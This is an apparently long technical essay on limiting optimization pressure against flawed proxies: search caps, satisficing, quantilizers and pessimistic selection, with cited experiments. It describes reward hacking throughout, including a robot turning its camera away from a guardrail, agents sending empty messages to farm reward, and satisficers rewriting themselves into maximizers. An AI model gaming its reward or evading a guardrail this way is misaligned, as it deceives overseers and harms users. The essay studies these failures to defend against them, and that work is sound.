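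A cap on search depth does not limit the planning horizon if the planner uses a *critic*, a network that estimates the future cost of the state where the simulation stops. LeCun's design in *A Path Towards Human-Level AI* (2022) includes a critic trained on stored experience to predict later values of the built-in costs. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a learned long-term value to a short-range planner so that it takes distant goals into account. In the paper's test, planning five steps ahead worked much better than planning one step ahead, but planning nine steps ahead eventually did no better than planning five.

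The critic makes a shallow planner more useful, but it can also lead a one-step search to a long-run exploit. For example, the kitchen robot has a guardrail that counts the people in its camera image. Whenever the camera has faced the wall, the guardrail cost has stayed low for a long time afterwards. A critic trained on this experience will rate such states highly, so a robot that plans only one step ahead may turn its camera to the wall. MONA also uses long-run value in a one-step choice, but takes that value from an overseer's forecast. LeCun's critic learns from the costs that actually followed, which is the kind of feedback MONA rules out.

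Training on search results undermines a cap on candidates less visibly, because each search may stay within its cap while the distribution it draws candidates from shifts. LeCun's slides describe "compiling" the planner into a policy. The system searches for good actions, trains the policy to produce them directly, and can then start the next search from that policy.

Suppose that the tenant's assistant runs best-of-ten, learns to reproduce the winners perfectly, and then repeats the process with the same scorer. The best of ten winners, each the best of ten, is the best of 100 original letters, so every round multiplies the effective number of candidates by ten:

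| Rounds | Equivalent search of the original model | KL from the latest model, in nats | KL from the original model, in nats | Share of exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best of 10 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1% |
| 2 | Best of 100 | 1.40 | 3.62 | 10% |
| 3 | Best of 1,000 | 1.40 | 5.91 | 63% |
| 4 | Best of 10,000 | 1.40 | 8.21 | over 99.9% |

An engineer who measures each search against the latest model gets a modest 1.40 nats every time, even as the policy drifts further from the original model. Real training copies the winners imperfectly, so the drift might be slower, or the policy might not learn rare exploits at all. The engineer can detect the drift by keeping the original model and measuring against it, and can reduce the drift by having people check the winners before training on them.

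### What the limits cost

A cap on search reduces performance most when the verifier is good. In the 2026 program-search experiment by Reddy M and Karmakar, a strict cap would have lost most of the gain from running each program and prevented no harm, because the verifier measured the true reward. In the beam searches by Dalal and colleagues, also from 2026, limiting the beam width to one would have lowered accuracy by several percentage points with the process reward model, but caused no reliable loss with perplexity.

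A cap loses much less of the possible gain when the proxy is mediocre. On the illustrative curve for best-of-n, a cap of 64 letters keeps nearly all of that gain. A cap on reasoning can also reduce safety, since the models Zaremba and colleagues tested resisted many attacks better when they had more computation for reasoning.

The loss from shallow planning depends on the task. In the formula from Jiang and colleagues, planning with γ at 0.9 when performance is judged at 0.99 could lose up to 90% of the largest possible value, even with a perfect model, but this worst case requires nearly all the reward to lie far ahead. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, identifies features of a task's rewards and dynamics that keep the loss smaller. A robot that reaches for a pan a metre away may lose almost nothing by planning only a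 few steps ahead. If it must first clear a space on the counter, it may never start, because clearing the space brings no benefit within those few steps.

A short horizon also rules out good plans whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top Go players first thought it was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer judging it in advance would probably not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would have had little chance of learning it. This would be a loss with no benefit, since the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the objective may be wrong, an overseer can't easily tell a brilliant surprise from an exploit, and MONA keeps the agent from learning either. Farquhar and colleagues think this loss outweighs the benefit for present systems, whose exploits developers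 can mostly detect and fix. They propose MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer follow.

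## Satisficing and quantilizing

Satisficing and quantilizing change how a system chooses among options, whereas a cap on candidates, depth or horizon still lets it pick the highest-scoring option it can find. A *satisficer* accepts any option whose score reaches a set threshold. A *quantilizer* picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by the proxy. Under either rule, an exploit with the highest possible score has no advantage over a legitimate output that also qualifies.

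### Stopping at good enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea of satisficing in the 1950s. He argued that people rarely have enough information or computing power to find the best option, so they search until they find one that meets their needs. Someone selling a house might decide to take the first offer above £300,000, because she can't know what every possible buyer would pay.

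Simon used satisficing to describe how people cope with their limits. It appeals to AI safety researchers because a machine that stops at "enough" seems to have no reason to push its objective to an extreme. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that satisficers are about as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their programmers find a very good way to forbid them from turning into maximizers. His satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a threshold. If it can rewrite itself, one such plan is to become a maximizer of the same score, since a maximizer would score at least as well. This may also be the easiest plan, because the satisficer can leave the work of finding a strategy to the maximizer.

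A commenter on his post described a case in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself to meet its threshold. Sally wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips from a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and then 10 if she turns down the 9. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5, which is below her threshold. If she first turns herself into a maximizer, she will hold out for the 10, which raises her expected prize to 9. An agent that chooses its whole strategy before the toss wouldn't need to rewrite itself, but it would still have to act exactly like a maximizer.

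The post's title overstates the general case, as several commenters pointed out. If an ordinary plan meets the threshold, a satisficer is indifferent between that plan and becoming a maximizer. The weakness of the definition is that it doesn't specify which acceptable plan the agent will choose.

Designers could instead cap the score, so that ten paperclips count for no more than nine. This rules out some wild gambles. A one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of getting 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10 and passes Sally's threshold, but it is worth almost nothing under the cap. However, an agent with a capped score is still a maximizer. Once it has nine paperclips, it can keep recounting them to become slightly more certain that it has them. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes a more radical approach that gives the agent no utility function.

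The tenant's assistant can't rewrite itself, but its threshold has the same gap. A letter that cites an invented statute and gets the top score passes any threshold that an honest letter can pass. Whether the assistant returns that letter depends on how it searches. The simplest method is to draw letters from the base distribution and stop at the first one that passes.

### Sampling until an output passes

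An agent searches in the same way if it keeps submitting plans until Bengio's gate approves one. If a share w of outputs pass, each passing output becomes 1/w times as likely as in the base distribution, because the system discards every failing draw and tries again. The passing outputs are the top fraction w by score, so this satisficer is a quantilizer with q = w. Its designer chooses the threshold, but q also depends on the generator and the task.

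A threshold that sounds modest can produce a very strong search. Suppose one letter in 1,000 is an exploit that always passes. If half of the honest letters pass, about 0.2% of accepted letters are exploits. If only one honest letter in 1,000 passes, about half are. If no honest letter can pass, as with the contradictory tests in *ImpossibleBench*, every accepted letter is an exploit.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this kind of search in programming. Language models wrote programs for short problems until one passed the unit tests of a standard benchmark, HumanEval or MBPP. Extended versions of the benchmarks, with many more tests, determined whether the program was correct. A program that passes the basic tests but fails the extended ones is a false positive. In one problem, the program had to return the positive numbers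 in a list. One false positive converted decimals to whole numbers, an error the basic tests missed because they contained only whole numbers.

The researchers drew at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. Among the programs that passed the basic tests, weaker models had a larger share of false positives. More sampling doesn't change this share for a given problem, so the share limits the accuracy that resampling can reach. For some weaker models, even unlimited sampling couldn't match the accuracy that GPT-4o achieved with a single program per problem. A subset of problems with poor basic tests accounted for much of the effect.

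Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1, gave each false positive a penalty between 0 and 8, and scored a problem 0 if no program passed within K attempts. With a penalty of 4, the best K was at most five for all four Llama and Code Llama models they compared, even though they assigned no penalty to computation. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was not to attempt the problem. When it was low, some models benefited from many more attempts.

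More attempts increase the rate of false positives, even though each draw is independent of the last, because problems differ in difficulty. Models solve the easy ones within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard problems, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

Suppose half of the problems are easy and half are hard. On easy problems, 80% of programs are correct and 1% are false positives, so the pass rate q is 0.81 and a program that passes is correct 99% of the time. On hard problems, 1% are correct and 1% are false positives, so q is 0.02 and a program that passes is correct only half the time. If a false positive has a reward of −4, the average reward per problem is 0.365 with one attempt, peaks at 0.42 with two and falls to −0.27 with 200. A cap on attempts helps here because it makes the system give up on problems where q is very small. An engineer could get much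 the same benefit by estimating q for each problem and having the system decline when q is too low.

People wrote these tests, and the false positives that Stroebl and colleagues examined were mostly ordinary mistakes, such as mishandling an empty list. Model-written tests could have different gaps, but the same arithmetic applies to any imperfect test, including Bengio's gate. If an agent resubmits plans until the gate approves one, mistaken approvals will make up a larger share of all approvals on tasks where the gate rarely approves a sound plan.

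### The quantilizer and its bound

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed fixing q instead of the threshold. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents her quantilizer as a formal version of satisficing. With q = 0.1, the tenant's assistant ranks the letters it might write by proxy score and picks one at random from the top tenth, in proportion to their probabilities in the base distribution. The proxy score has no effect on the choice when q is 1, and as q approaches 0 the assistant becomes a maximizer over the letters it is able to write.

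For an agent that acts in the world, the base distribution could weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. MIRI gives the example of a system whose task is to cure cancer. The system could lower cancer rates by making another fatal illness more common, and this plan might score highly on a badly specified objective. People would almost never do this, so a quantilizer would rarely choose it.

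The guarantee has a short proof. Let p(y) be the base probability of an output, Q(y) its probability under the quantilizer and c(y) the harm it does, which is zero or more. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of any output by at most 1/q, so Q(y) ≤ p(y)/q. Multiplying both sides by c(y) and adding over all outputs gives

Σ Q(y)c(y) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(y)c(y)

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of an output drawn at random from the base distribution. If one ordinary letter in 2,000 provokes the landlord into starting an eviction, then with q = 0.1 at most one quantilized letter in 200 will. The proof doesn't rely on the proxy being accurate, so the bound holds however badly the proxy is designed. The designer also doesn't need to know what the harm is, only that outputs from the base distribution rarely cause it.

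The quantilizer also partly answers Armstrong's objection. Becoming a maximizer is a good way to meet a threshold but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people hand a decision over to a maximizer once in a million cases, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will do so at most once in 100,000. This protection is weaker for a coding agent because programmers often write optimization programs, so such an action would be common in its base distribution.

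The cap applies to good outputs too. If one letter in 10,000 would settle the dispute at once, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing such a letter on each try. When a verifier is exact, quantilizing therefore loses most of the benefit of a large search, as does a strict limit on the number of candidates.

### Comparison with best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling multiplies the probability of any output by at most n, so the same proof limits its expected harm to n times the base rate. Best-of-10 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore have the same guarantee. But the best of ten letters averages the 90.9th percentile of the base distribution by proxy score, while the quantilizer's letter averages the 95th. Best-of-n needs 19 candidates to average the 95th percentile, which raises its bound to 19 times the base rate.

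The online discussion *explained simply quantilizers* describes best-of-n as a simpler method that is almost as good. In fact it is the smallest version of a quantilizer. A developer can't rank every letter a model might write, but can draw N letters and pick at random from the best qN of them. With N = 10 and q = 0.1, this is just best-of-10. Drawing more letters brings the result closer to an exact quantilizer:

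| Letters drawn (N) | Letters in the random choice | Average percentile by proxy score | Limit on the increase in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 90.9 | 10 times |
| 20 | 2 | 92.9 | 10 times |
| 100 | 10 | 94.6 | 10 times |
| 1,000 | 100 | 95.0 | 10 times |

The limit is the same in every row because a given letter y appears N × p(y) times on average among the N drafts, and the system returns each copy with probability at most 1/(qN). The probability of returning y is therefore at most p(y)/q for any N. Drawing more letters always loosens the bound for best-of-n, but a quantilizer can use extra computation to raise the average score without loosening it. The quantilizer is, however, the stronger search by KL divergence, at 2.30 nats against 1.40 for best-of-10.

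Taylor also proved that the quantilizer gets the highest average proxy score of any system whose expected harm never exceeds 1/q times the base rate, for every possible kind of non-negative harm. Because all the harm could come from a single output, the system can't return any output more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. Under this limit, a system maximizes its average proxy score by giving the top-scoring output as much probability as allowed, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities sum to one. They reach one when the top fraction q of the base distribution is used up, which makes the system a quantilizer.

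This result is useful to someone who knows a safe base distribution but nothing else about the harm. An engineer who knows more can often do better. For example, if she knew that exploits were always in the top 0.1% of the ranking, she could choose from just below that range and avoid them all.

### Choosing q when exploits are rare

In the earlier example, one letter in 1,000 is a worthless exploit with the top score, and the values of honest letters are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction q contains all of the exploits, so the quantilizer returns one with probability 0.001/q. The other letters in that fraction are the best of the honest ones. For q of at least 0.001, the expected value is

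[(q − 0.001)/q] × [1 − (q − 0.001)/1.998]

The first factor is the chance of picking an honest letter, and the second is the average value of the honest letters in the top fraction.

| q | Chance of an exploit | Quantilizer: expected value | Best-of-n with n ≈ 1/q: expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.941 | 0.900 |
| 0.045 | 2.2% | 0.956 | 0.936 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.896 | 0.896 |
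| 0.001 | 100% | 0 | 0.37 |

The quantilizer does best at about q = 0.045, where its expected value is 0.956. Best-of-n peaks at 0.94 with 31 candidates, so quantilizing removes just over a quarter of the loss that remains with best-of-n. It also returns an exploit less often, 2.2% of the time instead of 3.1%. A satisficer that samples until a letter scores at least 0.956 would do exactly as well as the quantilizer here, since 4.5% of letters reach that score.

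When q is too small, the quantilizer does worse than best-of-n. At q = 0.001 the top fraction consists entirely of exploits, so the quantilizer always returns one, while best-of-1,000 has a 37% chance of drawing none. Choosing q, like tuning n, requires at least a rough idea of how common exploits are. For small exploit rates, the best q is roughly the square root of twice the rate, or about 0.0014 if exploits are one in a million.

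### Where the guarantee gives out

A bound on the increase in harm gives little protection if the base distribution is already harmful. If 10% of the model's ordinary letters cite an invented statute, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 might return such a letter every time without violating its guarantee. Earlier training on a flawed proxy can produce such a base distribution.

Even a very low base rate of catastrophic harm may be too high because, as with a cap on candidates, small risks add up over many uses. With q = 0.01, keeping the chance of a catastrophe below 1% over a million uses requires a base rate below one in ten billion. Establishing that rate by observation, with 95% confidence, would require watching about 30 billion ordinary actions without seeing a catastrophe. If people have plainly never done the thing in question, an argument from human behaviour might replace the test, but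 it would depend on how closely the base distribution matches people.

The bound also concerns average harm. If the size of the harm has a heavy enough tail, the average may depend almost entirely on events too rare to appear in any sample. If the average under the base distribution is infinite, the bound sets no limit.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines the assumption that harm is never negative. The difference between the true reward and the proxy can go both ways, since a proxy may miss benefits as well as harms. Let k be the amount by which the proxy may overstate the average output of the base distribution, and c the most by which it can understate any single output. The quantilizer's average true reward is then at least its average proxy score minus

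k/q + c(1 − q)/q

With q = 0.1 and k = 0.01, the possible shortfall is 0.1 if the proxy never understates an output's value. If it can understate values by 0.1, the possible shortfall rises to 1.0. Some ordinary letters may have hidden harms and others hidden benefits that cancel out on average. A quantilizer could select the harmful letters and drop the beneficial ones, and this risk would not be visible in the average over ordinary letters.

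Carey proves that if the hidden part is unlimited in both directions, only plain imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. MIRI similarly reports that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad expected results.

The guarantee can also fail when harms from separate uses combine. Suppose 5% of ordinary letters threaten legal action and all of these fall in the top tenth. With q = 0.1, half of the letters the assistant returns will contain a threat. One such letter might do no harm, but if all ten tenants in a building send one on the same day, the landlord may sell the building and everyone could lose their home. The chance that ten ordinary letters all contain threats is about one in ten trillion. For ten quantilized letters it is about one in 1,000, which is 10¹⁰ times higher. If each letter did separate harm, the expected total harm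 would still be at most ten times the base level.

An agent that quantilizes at every step has this problem within a single task. If the kitchen robot makes ten movements and picks each from the top tenth of what a human cook might do next, a whole sequence can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it would be from the cook, instead of at most 10 times. The probability of a sequence that pours hot oil over someone could rise from one in a trillion to one in 100. To keep the overall factor at 10, the robot would have to choose each movement from the top 79%, which is hardly any selection. It could instead sample whole ten-step plans and pick from the best tenth, which keeps the factor at 10, but in a difficult task even the best tenth of ordinary plans may mostly fail.

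*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version of quantilizing that applies to a whole policy instead of separate choices. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action.) The paper models the unknown harm as an unknown penalty at each step, and an algorithm can compute the best policy in a reasonable amount of time. But it generalizes repeated quantilizing under the assumption that these penalties are independent, so it doesn't cover a disaster that requires a particular combination of harmless-looking steps.

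### When the base distribution is a learned imitator

Nobody has the true distribution of human actions, so a practical quantilizer would use a model trained to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why staying close to such a model may not keep a system close to the people the model imitates. The paper studies reinforcement learning with a limit on KL divergence from the imitator. Its argument starts with the imitator, which can't rule out everything people would never do because its training data is limited.

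Suppose human cooks never pour hot oil on the floor, but the imitator gives this action a probability of one in a million. A robot that does it with the same probability can have zero KL divergence from the imitator, but its KL divergence from the cooks is infinite. Training penalizes an imitator for giving too little probability to things people do, but does much less to stop it from giving some probability to things they never do.

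The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave. It favours simple hypotheses, halving a hypothesis's initial weight for each extra bit in its shortest program. Every such hypothesis has a variant in which people behave the same way until some event that has never happened before, and then do whatever earns the agent the most reward. Both fit the data so far equally well, so if the variant takes 20 more bits to write down, it keeps about a millionth of the original's weight, however much data the imitator has seen. The imitator must therefore allow at least about a one-in-a-million chance that people will suddenly start maximizing the agent's reward.

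An agent can exploit that small allowance by waiting for the unprecedented event and then switching to near-optimal pursuit of its reward. This strategy uses about 20 bits, or 14 nats, of KL divergence in total. More training data helps only because more of the simple events have already happened, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement is extremely slow, because the length of the shortest description of an event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

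A quantilizer based on such an imitator keeps its bound, but the bound is relative to the imitator's behaviour, not people's. With q = 0.01, an action that people would never take but that has a one-in-a-million probability under the imitator could occur once in 10,000 times. For a rare catastrophe, this difference between the imitator and people could make the guarantee useless.

The ideal imitator cannot be computed, and the theorem proves that a harmful policy exists within the limit but not that training would find it. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open-weight language model. Mixtral wrote the student's side of a conversation, and an agent built on the same model wrote the teacher's side. A second model rated how positive the tone of each student reply was, and the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 that increased with the rating. The researchers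 limited the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

The agents, acting as teachers, learned to send the student empty messages, which tended to bring empty replies. Each empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and because empty replies are short, many fit into one conversation. The agents used most of their KL budget on the first few empty messages. After that, silence was the natural continuation of the text, so it used almost none of the budget. The agents with a 20-nat budget also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, rated the unmodified model's teaching above that of the 20-nat agents in 89% of comparisons and above that of the 10-nat agents in 85%.

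Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the relevant conversations in the training data had a teacher who kept answering with silence. The 10-nat agents were therefore probably further from real teachers than they were from the model. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, the 10-nat agents sent empty messages about as often, and the 20-nat agents sent them more often. Developers who track KL per token could easily miss this, because the average per token falls as the conversation gets longer.

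The experiment supports only part of the theory. The agents exploited silence, a simple behaviour that the imitator hadn't ruled out. But the researchers point out that optimality isn't what makes silence simple, so the experiment doesn't confirm that near-optimal behaviour is generally simple. The result comes from one task and was, in their words, "not catastrophic, but it is bad".

One proposal is to replace the ordinary imitator with a more cautious one. It keeps a set of hypotheses about human behaviour that are still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three plausible hypotheses give pouring oil on the floor probabilities of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, and give putting the pan on a mat probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The cautious imitator uses 0 for the floor and 0.6 for the mat. The probability left over after all actions becomes the chance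 of asking a person for help. As long as the set includes the true description of human behaviour, this imitator never gives an action more probability than people do. A KL limit relative to it is then at least as strict as one relative to people, and a quantilizer based on it would take any action at most 1/q times as often as people do.

Like the ideal imitator, the exact method cannot be computed, and Cohen and colleagues report no experiments with it. They suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate the set, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since the ensemble might omit the hypothesis that matters.

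### Experiments with quantilizers

Few researchers have tested quantilizers. *Quantilization*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something people could build, and a commenter on Forethought's newsletter calls training a quantilizer an open problem. Both assessments seem too pessimistic for choosing among a language model's finished answers, where a developer only has to sample answers, score them and pick one at random from the top-scoring group. Both are more accurate for agents, because quantilizing an agent requires a base distribution over whole courses of action.

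Carey ran the main experiment, using three simulated games in which the proxy differed from the true score. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley had to reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot had to travel forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, and the true score was the game's score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey collected human demonstrations, ranked them by the proxy and trained networks to imitate only the top fraction q. He compared these quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximize the proxy.

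The maximizing agents exploited the proxy in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball player kept the ball bouncing between the bumpers. The quantilizers got better true scores than the maximizers in every game.

The quantilizers had much less success against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitating all the demonstrations, but those with larger q barely improved on imitation. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is true for the maximizing agents but not for imitation.

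The results don't match the theory either. Only Video Pinball meets the condition for the guarantee, because trapping the ball can lower the true score relative to the proxy but never raise it. Yet quantilizing worked best in Hopper. A shortage of training data may be part of the reason, since the top 1% of the demonstrations comes to only about 38 games in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball.

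## Pessimism about uncertain scores

Caps and quantilizers limit how strongly a system selects, regardless of how reliable each score is. *Pessimism* keeps the search going but lowers each candidate's score in proportion to the uncertainty about it. Suppose one letter to the landlord scores 3, give or take 2, and another scores 2, give or take 0.1. An assistant that subtracts the uncertainty gets 1 for the first letter and 1.9 for the second, so it picks the second. If the uncertainty estimates are good, a developer can keep adding candidates without the assistant returning more exploits. Coste and colleagues applied a variance penalty of this kind to their ensembles, using disagreement among five proxies to measure uncertainty.

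### Coverage and the cost of a large search

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how good an answer any method can guarantee when it samples from a fixed language model and scores the samples with a flawed proxy. Their answer depends on two quantities. One is ε, the typical size of the proxy's error on ordinary answers (the square root of the average squared error over the base distribution). The other is *coverage*, which measures how rare good answers are. If p(y) is the base probability of a letter and π(y) is the probability that some ideal writer would produce it, coverage is

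C = Σ π(y) × π(y)/p(y)

C is how many times more likely the ideal writer is than the assistant to write a given letter, averaged over the ideal writer's letters. If the ideal writer picks at random from the best 1% of the assistant's letters, C is 100. A lower C means good letters are easier to find.

Applied to a search's own outputs, the same formula shows that the proxy score can overstate the true reward by at most ε√C on average. In the earlier example, one letter in 1,000 is a worthless exploit with the top score, so ε² is 0.001. Best-of-1,000 has a C of about 500, so the bound is about 0.7. The actual overstatement is 0.63, which is close to the bound.

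Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a loss much smaller than ε√C compared with the ideal writer. For best-of-n, with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the loss is at most roughly

C/n + ε√n

if we leave out constants and a logarithm. The C/n part shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to include a good letter. The ε√n part grows because a larger sample is also more likely to include a letter that the proxy badly overrates. With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, this limit is lowest at about 740 candidates, where it is about 0.4, four times the 0.1 that ε√C gives. At 10,000 candidates the ε√n part alone reaches 1, so the guarantee is worthless.

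For large n, they also construct cases in which best-of-n loses about ε√n. These are worst cases, so they are compatible with the finding by Khalaf and colleagues that some proxies keep improving the true reward at every n.

### The pessimistic algorithm

Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm that maximizes the average proxy score minus β times the χ² divergence from the base distribution. This divergence equals (C − 1)/2 when C is computed for the system's own outputs. The algorithm therefore penalizes the quantity that lets proxy errors do damage, and a larger β keeps its outputs closer to the base distribution.

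Suppose the tenant's assistant uses β = 0.02 and its letters' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It then works as follows:

1. Draw n letters and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, score − λ)/β over those letters equals 1. Here λ is about 0.8.
3. Go through a set of sampled letters one at a time and accept each with probability (score − λ)/(1 − λ). A letter scoring 0.9 has a 50% chance, and a letter scoring below 0.8 has none.
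4. Return the first accepted letter. If the sample runs out, return one more letter without selection.

On average the assistant accepts a letter after about ten tries, and no letter becomes more than about ten times as likely as in the base distribution, however large n is. Extra letters only make the cutoff more accurate and reduce the chance of running out of letters. So the algorithm stays safe at large n mostly because it stops using the extra computation to select harder.

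"Pessimism" is a slightly misleading name because the algorithm does not identify which letters have uncertain scores, and it always accepts any exploit it encounters that scores 1. Its protection comes from limiting selection overall, much as a quantilizer does. In the rare-exploit example, the best β is about 0.003, which gives an average value of 0.950, between the best results for best-of-n (0.94) and a quantilizer (0.956).

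For a fixed β, once n is somewhat larger than 1/β, the loss is at most a constant times

ε√C + βC + ε²/β

The guarantee doesn't depend on the number of candidates, so a larger search can't weaken it. If β = ε/√C, all three terms are equal and the guarantee matches the best any method can achieve, up to a constant. With a KL penalty, no choice of β gives this guarantee. A KL penalty can also make a single letter about e^(1/β) times as likely, or about e⁵⁰ times when β = 0.02.

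Huang and colleagues call their algorithm "scaling-monotonic", but they add in a footnote that quality can still fall as n grows, though not below the guaranteed level. The guarantee also assumes that rewards have a known maximum and that ε is small for the given prompt. If ε is 0.1 and C is 100, the guarantee allows a loss as large as the whole range of rewards. Choosing the ideal β requires knowing ε and C, and developers usually know neither.

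### How the algorithm did in experiments

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics, and college mathematics and chemistry. They generated about 20,000 answers to each question and checked the final answers, so the true reward was simply whether an answer was right. The table gives the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy, compared with no selection, at a budget of 8,192 candidates:

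| Reward model | Mistral-7B, best-of-n | Mistral-7B, pessimism | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-n | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −12.1 | +4.2 | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +22.5 | +25.4 | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +58.3 | +57.3 | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM (the largest) | +63.7 | +53.2 | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-n produced worse answers than no selection, and pessimism prevented this. With the strongest, pessimism reduced Mistral's gain by about ten points, even though the researchers reported the best β they tried and did not tune n for best-of-n. When they tuned n, best-of-n performed about as well as the pessimistic algorithm.

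They suspect this is because right-or-wrong rewards suit best-of-n. Their theory shows that a tuned best-of-n is already close to optimal if the ideal model doesn't make any single answer vastly more likely than the base model does. An ideal model that picks evenly among the correct answers meets this condition. Grading whole proofs instead of final answers might favour pessimism more, but the study didn't test this.

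### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues think the algorithm from Huang and colleagues is too conservative because it discourages all departures from the base distribution equally. Their method, called caution, penalizes individual answers instead. It reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for visiting situations it can't yet predict.

Their method uses the reward model's internal representation of an answer, the list of numbers that one of its middle layers computes. They trained a small second network, the predictor, to reproduce this representation for ordinary answers to GSM8K training questions. The predictor should do well on answers like those it saw in training and badly on strange ones. The pessimistic score is

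proxy score − λ × (prediction error)²

where λ here is the strength of the penalty. The system then returns the candidate with the highest pessimistic score. Training the predictor needs questions and sampled answers but no human labels, and computing the penalty costs about as much as running the reward model.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the system selects by the reward model alone, by the penalty alone and by both together:

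| Selection by | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, peak | MATH-500, n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, peak | BIG-Bench Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K with 512 candidates, the combined score gave accuracy 9.6 points higher than the reward model did. The paper describes accuracy as improving at every number of candidates, but by these figures accuracy with the combined score fell 1.5 points from its peak, so the penalty removed most, but not all, of the decline.

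The results on the other two benchmarks are stranger, because choosing the most familiar-looking answer without a reward model beat both alternatives. The reward model was so poor on these problems that using it made the results worse. This is encouraging for the penalty, which the researchers had trained only on GSM8K, but it doesn't show that the penalty can make a good proxy safe to optimize.

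The penalty may lower a wrong answer's rank for reasons other than the error. In one of the paper's examples, a long wrong answer about laundry ranked first of 1,000 by reward score and 996th after the penalty. It had also ignored the required format, and Yu and colleagues think this is probably why the predictor rated it as unusual. A wrong answer in the right format might have kept its high rank.

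The method wasn't very sensitive to the penalty's strength. With 60% or 80% of the weight on the penalty, GSM8K accuracy at 512 candidates was 80% to 81%. The predictor's training target mattered much more. When the researchers trained it to reproduce the output of a random network instead of the reward model's representation, accuracy at 512 candidates never exceeded 75%. Larger predictors, which matched the representation more closely, did slightly worse than small ones. The researchers' explanation is that a very good predictor is also accurate on strange answers, so the method no longer detects them.

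Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats best-of-n in a simplified linear model. In that model, the proxy is exactly right about a few features that matter, and its errors come only from other, irrelevant features. The proof therefore assumes that unfamiliarity and error go together, but a developer would want to know whether they do.

### Judging by win rate

Both papers treat best-of-n as flawed, but *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) argues that the earlier theory judged it too harshly. Developers mostly train reward models on comparisons between pairs of answers, and they often evaluate chat systems with such comparisons too. Sriraman and Block therefore measure a method by its *win rate*, the chance that its answer is better than an ordinary one, with ties counting as half. They measure the proxy's error by how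 often it misorders two ordinary answers. In the rare-exploit example, it misorders about one pair in 500.

By this standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The cases where it performed poorly in the earlier theory involve rare answers with very large rewards, which hardly affect a win rate. Sriraman and Block also construct cases in which the algorithm from Huang and colleagues does far worse than a simpler alternative.

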